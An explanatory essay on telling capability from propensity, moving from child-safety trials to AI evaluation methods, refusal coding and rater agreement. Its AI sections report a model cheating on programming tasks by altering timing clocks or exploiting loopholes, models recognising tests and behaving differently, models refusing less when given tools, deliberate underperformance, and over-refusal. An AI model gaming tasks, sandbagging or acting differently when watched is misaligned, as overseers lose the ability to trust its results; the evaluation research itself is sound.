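Next, Hanratty and colleagues changed the consequences. A child who left the gun alone and told an adult could play outside or choose another activity, and a child who did not had to practise instead of playing. Four of the five children began to follow the rule reliably. The fifth, a boy who seemed to enjoy the attention he got during practice, began to follow it reliably once failing meant sitting on a chair for two minutes while the researcher did paperwork. All five still followed the rule two and a half weeks later.

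The two children who got it right once before the incentives must already have had the capability. For them at least, the incentives changed their propensity, just as paying the postman would change his. This is the advantage of observing behaviour while varying one condition at a time. Hanratty and colleagues could not have known from a single failure in situ whether to teach the children more or to reward them.

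However, training on the spot complicates the test, because a child whom a researcher has caught beside a planted gun may well guess that the next gun is planted too. Hanratty and colleagues had also told the children that reporting a gun could earn them time outside. The children's later scores show what they do when they find a gun at preschool and could earn playtime by reporting it. The scores are weaker evidence of what they would do if they found a gun in a bedside drawer at home, where the researchers did not test them. Kelso and colleagues reduced a related problem by testing children in rooms where they had not trained them.

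### Does the benefit shrink as the test gets closer to life?

Reis, Häßler and colleagues argue that it does in *Knowledge hardly translates to reality* (2022), on the basis of a much larger trial. They tested a programme that teaches girls with mild intellectual disabilities to recognise and resist sexual abuse. They randomly assigned 103 girls by school, 64 to the programme and 39 to an equally long course on traffic safety with the same kinds of exercises. Most of the girls were aged eight to twelve.

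The girls took four tests before the training, just after it and three months later. A board game tested what they knew. For the verbal report, they watched a short film that stopped before the adult made a request, and said what they would do. In the role play, a trainer wearing a hat played the adult. In the in situ test, the girl was waiting in a room when an actor she had no reason to suspect came in, made small talk and then made a request she ought to refuse. Three raters, who did not know which course a girl had taken, scored the verbal report, the role play and the in situ test from 0 to 10.

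The board game used a different scale, so each gap between the groups is divided by the standard deviation of the girls' scores before the training, a measure of their spread. This makes the four gaps roughly comparable.

| Test | Advantage of trained girls just after training | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Verbal report | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Role play | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| In situ | 0.6 | 0.0 |

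The advantage falls from row to row at both times, as Reis and colleagues say. In the in situ tests in the weeks just after training, the trained girls were ahead by 1.15 points out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 2.25, so the researchers' conclusion that these tests revealed no improvement is a little too pessimistic about that period. But this advantage disappeared when they left out cases that had departed from the protocol, and such departures were common. They could not rate about a third of the in situ tests, for example because an actor strayed from the script or a teacher walked in.

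The advantage had disappeared by the third test, partly because the other girls had improved. Their average in situ score rose from 2.57 to 3.49 without any training in the subject. Reis and colleagues suspect that the girls learned something from meeting an actor several times. If so, the in situ test was a modest form of training, and the comparison understates the programme's effect.

Both groups scored higher in situ than in the role play on all three occasions. Just after the training, for example, the trained girls averaged 3.35 in situ and 2.57 in the role play. The two tests used different situations, and the in situ ones may simply have been easier to resist. But a role play also requires pretending, so someone who pretends badly can look less capable than she is. Some girls did not seem to understand the idea of playing a role, and one trainer felt uneasy about playing the offender.

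Other programmes do not clearly follow the pattern either. *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse*, a meta-analysis, found average effects of 0.28 with questionnaires, 0.67 with vignettes and 0.49 with staged situations. The last figure comes from a single study, so it cannot overturn the result of Reis and colleagues, but it suggests that the type of test affects results in ways that a simple progression from knowledge to action doesn't predict.

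### Teenagers who refuse a beer

Researchers can leave a disabled gun in a playroom to see what children do, but they can hardly have an actor offer beer to thirteen-year-olds at a party. People who teach adolescents to refuse alcohol and drugs have therefore relied mostly on role play. Rohrbach, Graham and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluation of Resistance Skills Training Using Multitrait-Multimethod Role Play Skill Assessments*, tested students from a school programme against alcohol use. Each student responded to an offer of beer in a role play, and the student, another student and an adult rated the response.

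Students who had practised refusing scored higher and felt more confident about refusing than students who had taken a different prevention course. They were also more likely to use two of the four techniques in the curriculum: giving a reason or excuse, and putting pressure back on the person making the offer. The training clearly changed how they handled the scene, but it is harder to establish whether the ratings measured skill at refusing rather than acting talent or likeability.

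In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to examine such questions. The tester measures at least two attributes by at least two methods and tabulates the correlations between all the scores. In the invented example below, the attributes are a student's skill at refusing alcohol and intention to stay sober, and the methods are the student's own rating and an adult observer's. The diagonal figures are reliabilities.

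| | Skill, own rating | Intention, own rating | Skill, observer | Intention, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, own rating | 0.75 | | | |
| Intention, own rating | 0.60 | 0.75 | | |
| Skill, observer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 | |
| Intention, observer | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The student's and the observer's ratings of skill correlate at only 0.30, though they should agree closely if the ratings mainly reflected skill and intention. Ratings of skill and intention correlate at 0.60 when they come from the same rater, even though the two attributes are different. An observer who likes a confident student may rate her higher on both, and a modest student may rate himself lower on both.

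The size of this method effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that the attribute, the rater and chance contribute independently to every score, in the same proportions. Let t be the share of the variance that comes from the attribute, m the share that comes from the rater, and r the true correlation between skill and intention. Then:

- Same attribute, different raters: t = 0.30
- Different attributes, different raters: t × r = 0.15, so r = 0.5
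- Different attributes, same rater: t × r + m = 0.60, so m = 0.45
- Reliability: t + m = 0.75

The rater accounts for 45% of the variance in each score and the attribute for 30%. The reliability of 0.75 does not separate the two, because a rater has the same leanings every time.

*Convergent and discriminant validity for assessment of skill* (Graham, Rohrbach and colleagues, 1989) applied the method to a role-played offer of alcohol. Five people, representing three perspectives, watched or took part in each scene and rated the student's refusal skill and intention to drink in future. Graham and colleagues compared several statistical models and concluded that the ratings measured both well. Students who had practised resisting offers scored higher on the underlying skill factor.

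Agreement among raters is better evidence than one observer's opinion, but all the raters were judging the same performance. If a student refuses firmly because adults are watching, every rater sees a firm refusal, and their agreement counts as evidence of the student's skill. To detect a method effect of role play itself, a researcher has to compare role play with another method.

*Development and validation of a behavioral measure of drug refusal skills*, a project at Virginia Tech, used role play to measure how well American seventh and eighth graders, usually aged 12 to 14, could refuse drugs. The researcher based the scenes on focus groups in which students described how their peers press them to use drugs. The new measure showed promising agreement with other measures of the same attributes, but the method of measurement also had a large effect on scores. The researcher took this as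 a sign that role play and self-report measure different constructs, and left open which is more valid.

A role play and a questionnaire may disagree because students do not know how they behave, or because they can perform a refusal that they would never use. The matrix cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to compare both measures with what the students do when a friend offers them a real drink. In a second study, the researcher did address one of several disputes about what makes a refusal good, the worry that adults were rewarding refusals that would lose a teenager his friends. Other students watched the role plays and did not reject those who scored highly.

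### Weaknesses of staged occasions

Behaviour seems a better guide to later behaviour than words are, but a test of behaviour provides a much smaller sample. A questionnaire can cover twenty situations in ten minutes, while an in situ test usually covers one, and small features of that situation can change the result. According to *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*, a randomised trial, children who had just played a violent video game were more likely to touch a real handgun. The same child might therefore pass an in situ test one day and fail it the next.

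The usual answer to a small sample is a larger one. If a single occasion measures an individual's tendency with reliability r, the average over k comparable occasions has the reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, five occasions give a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Researchers who only want to know how many children in a group would touch a gun need just one occasion per child, because chance differences between children largely average out. Measuring a particular child's behaviour takes several occasions, but the child may be suspicious by the third time they find an unattended gun.

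A test needs varied situations as well as many of them. Ledbetter-Cho, Lang and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral Skills Training to Improve the Abduction-Prevention Skills of Children with Autism*, had actors try four kinds of lure, the simplest being a plain request, on each of four children. A later study by Ledbetter-Cho and others, *Teaching Children with Autism Abduction-Prevention Skills May Result in Overgeneralization*, raised the problem that children may also refuse to go with people such as police officers. A tester who stages only dangerous situations would give these children full marks, so detecting over-refusal requires including requests that a child should accept.

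People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. Psychologists call this reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s believed they had seen it among the workers. Reactivity is likely in an announced role play, so a good performance is better evidence of capability than of propensity. In an experiment published in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* in 1982, children with learning disabilities and poor social skills learned to respond well in role plays but did not behave differently at school.

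Being watched may not explain the whole gap between role play and life, because in the role play the researcher also tells the child that there is a gun and asks what she would do about it. To isolate the effect of being watched, a researcher would have to keep the situation the same and vary only whether the subject knows about the observer. In situ tests try to remove that knowledge but don't always fully succeed. The girls in the trial by Reis and colleagues could see the video camera and knew that it was running, even if they took the actor for a stranger. AI developers face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model detects that it is probably being tested.

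Failures in situ are harder to interpret than successes. Many of the children who failed Kelso's test said afterwards that they had not seen the gun. Some may have been telling the truth, although the videos often showed them looking towards it in plain sight. If others were lying, they probably knew they had done wrong, and teaching them the rule again would not have addressed the problem.

Children can also get the same score for different reasons. Reis and colleagues gave the lowest score both to girls who went along with the request and to girls who did nothing. Some of those who did nothing may have been too frightened to speak, and they would need different help from girls who saw no reason to refuse. One of Hanratty's four-year-olds moved the gun away from a table, then ran off and told an adult, but scored 0 because he had touched it. The rule is sensible, since a well-meaning child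 can still set off a loaded gun, but his 0 means something different from that of a child who points the gun at a classmate.

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by recording each step as well as the total score, and by filming the child's face to see whether they noticed the gun. They can also add a role play, as with the doctor who does not wash her hands, to find out whether a child who failed in situ has the skill.

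### Deceiving children safely

An in situ test works only if the subject does not know about it, so researchers have to deceive children, and sometimes frighten them. Parents can give informed consent, but a child can agree only to an outline that leaves out the important part. Some designs also require researchers to leave dangerous behaviour uncorrected at first. Hanratty and colleagues tested each child at least three times before any training and gave no feedback, so they watched four-year-olds handle a gun dangerously and then took it away without comment.

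Reis and colleagues justify the deception by arguing that if a milder test wrongly suggests that a programme works, parents and carers will believe that a girl can protect herself when she cannot. This is a strong argument when the programme is meant for wide use and no milder test would reveal the failure. It is weaker when earlier trials have shown that a programme fails, because the children then go through the deception and nobody learns much.

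The gun studies used fairly simple safeguards. Hanratty and colleagues used guns that could not hold bullets or fire. They watched through a baby monitor and went in after a minute at most, or immediately if a child touched the gun. Kelso and colleagues gave the untrained group skills training after the tests.

Tests with actors need closer control. In the trial by Reis and colleagues, the actor followed a script. If the girl began to comply, he immediately made an excuse, such as a phone call, and left. If she refused, he accepted it politely and left. If she did nothing, he waited 30 seconds and then excused himself. An adult she trusted waited outside throughout. The trainer then returned and gave her five minutes to mention what had happened. If she said nothing, the researchers asked her parents whether she had told them. Counselling was available, and if a girl withdrew because of bad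 feelings, the researchers recorded it as an adverse event, however slight the cause. Such events were about as common among the girls who had taken the traffic course as among the others.

*Cluster randomised-control trial for an Australian child protection education program* describes plans for a milder encounter. An interviewer leaves the room to make a phone call, and a stranger comes in and asks the child to leave with him or her. The stranger then remembers a forgotten bag, asks the child to keep the visit secret, drops a pen and leaves. The visit takes about a minute, and the interviewer then returns within 30 seconds and gives the child six opportunities to mention the stranger, for example by wondering aloud about the pen. Each child is tested only once, either just after the programme or six months later, which limits distress and prevents children from learning from earlier tests.

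## Capability and propensity in AI models

Researchers who leave a gun in a playroom can test each child only a few times before the child suspects something. An evaluator can easily collect a large sample of an AI model's behaviour by making the same request 300 times, and if each conversation starts afresh, the model has no memory of the earlier ones. The evaluator still has to work out what the behaviour is evidence of, and successes are more informative than failures.

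### One success and 300 refusals

If a model writes a working program for a task that is new to it, it can evidently do that task. If it fails, the evaluator can conclude much less, because the instructions may have been unclear, the length limit too tight or a necessary tool missing. A single genuine success can therefore support a claim about capability despite many failures.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously treats one passed test as too little to establish a capacity. This is right for short answers. A model that picks the correct option out of four may have guessed, and one that solves a famous puzzle may have seen the solution in its training text. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when a model writes a long program that runs correctly on new data. Even then, the result shows only that the model can do the task sometimes, and a user who needs it done every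 morning will want to know how often it succeeds.

Similarly, a single case shows that a model sometimes complies with harmful requests, but even a long run of refusals can't show that it never does. The refusals only put an upper limit on how often it complies.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this limit, the rule of three. If the model complies with a proportion p of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no compliance in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

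(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty 300-trial evaluations would have no compliances.

Even with a bound of 1%, a service that receives 100,000 such requests a day could comply with nearly 1,000 of them. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials with no compliance.

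The trials also have to be independent, which they often aren't. An evaluator may reach 300 trials by writing 30 requests and sending each one ten times. If the model always responds to the same request in the same way, she has made only 30 observations, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

The bound also applies only to requests of the kind she tested, sent in the way she sent them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight models in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models had software tools and instructions to use them. All eight refused less often in the second setting, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. A bound based on the conversations would have been badly wrong for some of these models once they had tools.

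### Capable if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed an account of capability in 2024 that helps to explain why failures count for less. According to the summary in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are there because Harding and Sharadin don't want to commit themselves to models having intentions. In their fuller version, a model can do X if there are conditions under which, reliably across a suitable range of tasks, its output succeeds at X whenever that output is best explained as an attempt at X. The conditions include how the evaluator words the prompt and how the software picks each word from the model's predictions.

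An evaluator can test whether an output was an attempt at X by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the + sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets 23 + 34 right, but it answers 57 to 24 + 34 too. Its correct answer to the first sum was a coincidence and does not count towards a capability for addition.

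An evaluator who follows this account collects many outputs, discards those that were not attempts at X, and checks how reliably the rest succeed. She repeats this under other conditions until she finds a set in which the model does well, since the account requires only one. If she finds none, the model may still be capable of X under conditions she didn't try.

Harding and Sharadin discuss an objection to their own account. A developer might train a model so thoroughly against writing hate speech that no prompt could ever make it try. Most people would say that the training had removed the capability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and on their account it would then still have the capability. They are unsure whether this conditional is clearly true or false in such a case. They suggest a possible amendment, which requires that the model have some action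 practically available to it that would bring about the result. For a text model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

The amendment deals with the imaginary case, but an evaluator testing a real model still cannot check every prompt. A more everyday difficulty is that behaviour often doesn't show what an output was meant to do. For example, a vague reply to a harmful request could be a poor attempt to help or a polite way of not helping.

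### Drawing out a capability

Elicitation is the choice of instructions, tools, number of attempts and training that evaluators use to draw out a behaviour. The same model can get very different scores depending on these choices.

Instructions can help even when they add no facts about the task. Many models do better if the prompt contains a few solved examples or asks them to work through the problem before answering. According to Harding and Sharadin, the examples make a model more likely to attempt the right task, whereas working step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does.

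The required answer format can also make a test understate a model's ability. Psychologists test whether children understand that another person can hold a false belief, and AI researchers have given similar tests to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a model without conversational training may fail such a test because it cannot answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right continuation of the story than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can be unfair for a related reason, since people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

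Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run all ten answers and keep one that works. Someone who asks for medical advice and can't tell good answers from bad ones has to pick blindly, so their chance of picking a good one is still 20%.

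Tools change what the evaluator is testing. A model that gets long multiplications wrong may get them right with a calculator, but that capability belongs to the model and the calculator together. Tools can also remove capabilities. If a filter blocked every harmful reply, the combined system could not give harmful help, although the model on its own still could.

Further training is the most powerful of these methods and the hardest to interpret. If a model performs a task well after brief training on examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If the training was long, it may have taught the model something new. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing needed for the extra training could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

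A claim that a model cannot do a task means little without a description of what the evaluator tried. The model may have failed only because the evaluator tested it once, under poor conditions.

### Three scores for one model

Even after good elicitation, an evaluator still has to score the outputs. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is assuming some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

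The research organisation METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduces as the flagship of a new family of three models. METR gives models programming tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

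Sol often cheated by breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might alter the clock that times it. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and that Sol's result depends heavily on how one treats the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | What the treatment assumes |
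|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Cheating shows the same ability as doing the task |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's outputs are the same in all three rows. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes that under that rule, Sol's estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and lower than Claude Mythos's, both Anthropic models.

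Harding and Sharadin's account supports excluding the cheating attempts, since altering a clock is not an attempt to make a program faster. But this discards data from some of the most informative tasks. If the model tends to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest, the remaining attempts will also overstate its ability. Counting cheating as failure understates its ability whenever the model cheated on a task it could have done honestly. Another weakness of the two higher estimates is that they are extrapolated far beyond the longest tasks in the set.

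The cheating is also evidence about propensity. Someone deciding whether to let Sol work unsupervised might care more about how often it cheats than about whether its time horizon is 11 or 71 hours.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The difference between test scores and real use matters most where a mistake could be deadly. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The test scores support that worry only if an untrained person can turn a model's answers into successful laboratory work.

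Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time. They worked without teachers on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

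Four of the 77 people with model access completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with model access cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result therefore rules out a very large benefit for these novices, but not a moderate one.

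Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also recorded 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is less reliable than the preregistered comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

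The models do very well on written tests but helped participants little. This may be because experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and many participants could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Some participants may also have used the models badly, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

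The written tests measure what a model can do, while the trial measured what novices can do with a model after four hours of training in using it. The trial's result can change when models improve or when people get better at using them. The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Refusal and inability

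A model that gives no harmful help may have refused, or it may have been unable to help. The rate of harmful compliance is a product of two quantities:

rate of harmful compliance = share of requests attempted × success rate when attempting

Suppose one model attempts 10% of harmful requests and always succeeds, while another attempts all of them and succeeds 10% of the time. Both complete 10% of the requests. If the second model becomes skilled enough to succeed twice as often, it will complete 20%, but the first will stay at 10% as long as it keeps refusing the rest.

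*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows how large the second cause can be. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page, and varied the language of the request, the page and the answer. The model could fetch the page with a tool call before answering. A judge model marked each answer as harmful or not, and an automated audit sorted a sample of the non-harmful answers by what had happened.

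The table shows the audit results for the four smallest models when they had to answer in the language of the page. Deflection means the model declined because of difficulties with the language, and failure means it produced nothing usable. The last row contains answers that were judged at least partly harmful in the audit, contrary to the first judgement.

| What the answer was | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
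|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50.5% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 25.0% |
| Deflection | 8.4% | 25.7% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Failure | 28.4% | 39.0% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Harmful after all | 12.6% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

For Chinese and Hindi together, 40.0% of the non-harmful answers were refusals and 51.5% were deflections or failures. The second figure includes generic answers with no practical content, which a model may give because it is confused or because it is holding back. It drops to 34.5% if these don't count as failures.

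The small models often did not understand what the user wanted. In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise in English the goal of each request. The small models succeeded for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language.

When the requests themselves were in these four languages rather than English, the small models' share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, counting only requests for which they had fetched the page. The estimated share of failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, and refusals stayed at about 25%. An evaluator who looked only at harmful answers would have thought the models had become more careful.

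In the audit, between 70.4% and 90.9% of the larger models' non-harmful answers were real refusals, depending on the language and the group of models. No person checked the audit's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comprehension test used separate outputs, so it cannot show why any particular answer failed. Adding a harmless request of similar difficulty would help show this. A model that summarises an ordinary Swahili page well but does not summarise a harmful one is probably refusing.

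### Measuring one without the other

An evaluator can measure a propensity by choosing tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) did this for four propensities, including risk aversion and readiness to answer questions without knowing the answer. One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

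More capability never hurts on a task, but one can have too much or too little of a propensity. Psychologists often describe the effect of ability on success with an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a is the steepness of the curve. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

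P(success) ∝ σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the limits of the band in which it leads to the right choice. The paper rescales the result so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. A tendency to refuse would fit this description, although the paper did not test it. When the tendency is too weak, the model complies with harmful requests, and when it is too strong, the model also declines harmless ones.

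The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of each tendency and estimated its strength from the models' choices. The estimates predicted behaviour on tasks not used to make them. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies, the results are less informative about the milder tendencies models have in ordinary use.

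To measure a dangerous capability, developers instead remove the propensity to refuse. They test a version of the model trained not to refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. A model that declines every question in a test of dangerous biology scores zero, and the evaluator learns nothing about what it knows. The developer needs to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed, if somebody removed them, or if a later version refused less. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues gave their novices models whose safety classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) were switched off. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

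A high score from a helpful-only version of a model is weak evidence of how often the public version will help with requests like those in the test. The public version's extra training may also have changed its abilities somewhat. The developer therefore needs to test the helpful-only version for capability and the public version for propensity.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a propensity test because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, as a suspicious child may in an in situ test. Clues that a scenario is a test can include an invented company with an implausible name, a folder that contains only the files needed for the task, and a harmful request that is blunter than real ones tend to be.

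When a model can recognise tests, the rule of three can give an upper bound that is far too low. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of an evaluator's trials as tests and refuses in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. If she sees no compliance in 300 trials, only the 60 that the model did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound for compliance in ordinary use is then about 3/60, or 5%, but she will report 3/300, or 1%.

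She usually doesn't know the 80% figure either. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read it can count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI gave METR this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. The count is likely to be too low, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without writing about them. It can also be too high, if a model that mentions a possible test would have behaved the same way without suspecting one.

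Recognising that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. A model may help to rob a bank it believes is fictional, because nobody will lose any money, but refuse if the bank is real. In a capability test, a model could also deliberately underperform, which would make its failures even weaker evidence of inability.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real conversations. They can also measure the effect of the clues by sending the same request with and without them and comparing the answers. This kind of experiment is easier to run on a model that starts each conversation afresh than on a child, who would remember the first gun when she found the second.

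## Coding responses and agreement between raters

To calculate a refusal rate, someone has to decide which responses count as refusals, a step researchers call coding. The result can depend as much on the coding rules as on the subject. For example, the four-year-old who moved a gun off a table and fetched an adult scored 0.

### From a response to a code

Suppose that a man asks a model to write a letter that will trick his grandmother out of her savings. Four codes cover most of what the model might do:

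| Code | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | Declines and adds nothing |
| Partial refusal | Declines to write the letter, but explains how families can spot such letters |
| Partial compliance | Writes an opening that wins her trust, but leaves out the request for money |
| Full compliance | Writes the whole letter |

The coder also needs to know whether to code each reply or the whole conversation. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in conversations of up to ten turns. Their judge model codes each reply without seeing the earlier turns, and the most compliant reply determines the code for the whole conversation. This judge could miss a harmful letter that the model writes one innocent-looking paragraph at a time. Coding by conversation also produces more false alarms. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent,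 a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 40% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95^10).

Raters work from a manual that defines the codes and explains how to apply them in difficult cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models word their refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Following their manual, raters read the whole response and code what it provides, because a model may announce a refusal and then do the task. Wang and colleagues have a similar rule for disclaimers. They count step-by-step harmful instructions as full compliance, however many warnings surround them, and count a discussion of ethics with nothing usable in it as a refusal.

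The choice of boundary between codes can greatly change the results. In one of the multi-turn tests by Wang and colleagues, 28.5% of conversations reached full compliance and another 44.1% reached only partial compliance. The rate of harmful compliance was therefore 28.5% or 72.6%, depending on whether partial compliance counts. A different boundary can even reverse which of two models looks safer.

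The manual also determines which attribute the codes measure. Suppose the model writes the whole letter, but so clumsily that no grandmother would fall for it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, told its raters to ignore whether harmful instructions would work, so they would code the letter as full compliance. Wang and colleagues ask whether the response gives the user a harmful capability, so their raters might well code it differently. The first rule comes closer to measuring propensity, while the second also measures capability.

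### Training raters and keeping them steady

The first draft of a coding manual usually needs revising once raters apply it to real responses. Li and colleagues revised theirs in three rounds, each time coding 20 to 25 responses, discussing the disagreements and changing the rules. Two of them then coded another 100 responses independently and calculated their agreement before settling the disputed cases. The order matters because settling those cases removes the disagreement being measured.

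The two raters agreed completely on whether the model had complied and on the reason it gave for refusing. They had helped to write the manual, so raters who had only the text might agree less. *A Coin Flip for Safety* relied partly on hired raters, who first had to pass a quiz of ten coded examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the raters' codes and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

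Raters who know which responses come from a new safety method may see the improvement they hope for. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes models that take spoken input refuse more harmful requests. They did not tell their raters which model had produced a response, whether the method was on, or what the judge model's verdict was.

Blinding raters to the source of a response fails if the response itself reveals the source. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compared a model's ordinary responses with those it gave when instructed to refuse supportively and suggest sources of help. The raters saw unlabelled pairs, but they could probably often guess which response was which. In the full evaluation, 95% of responses under the new instructions referred the user to outside help, compared with 65% of the ordinary ones.

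Raters' standards can also drift. After coding a hundred complete letters, for example, a rater can start to see half a letter as mild. Researchers can detect drift by slipping responses that a rater coded weeks ago into a later batch. They can also have a second rater code a sample from every batch (double coding), instead of checking agreement only at the start. If raters' standards change between a test before training and a test after it, the resulting difference in scores will look like an effect of the training.

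A company may update a judge model without notice, and replacing one judge with another can change the results a great deal. Wang and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the same 190 replies. GPT-4o rated 12.1% of them as fully compliant, and GPT-5.2 rated 4.7% that way. They chose GPT-5.2 as their judge, partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of responses to which two raters give the same code. Lin and colleagues used it to check their judge model against people, who labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe:

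| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The people and the judge agreed on 271 + 183 = 454 responses, or 90.8%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The people labelled 62.8% of the responses safe, and the judge labelled 54.8% safe. If both had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on "safe" for 34.4% of the responses (0.628 × 0.548) and on "unsafe" for 16.8% (0.372 × 0.452), a total of 51.2%.

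Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With observed agreement Po and chance agreement Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.81

Agreement between the judge and the people had a kappa of 0.81, which is 81% of the way from chance to complete agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa with conventional labels such as "moderate" or "substantial".

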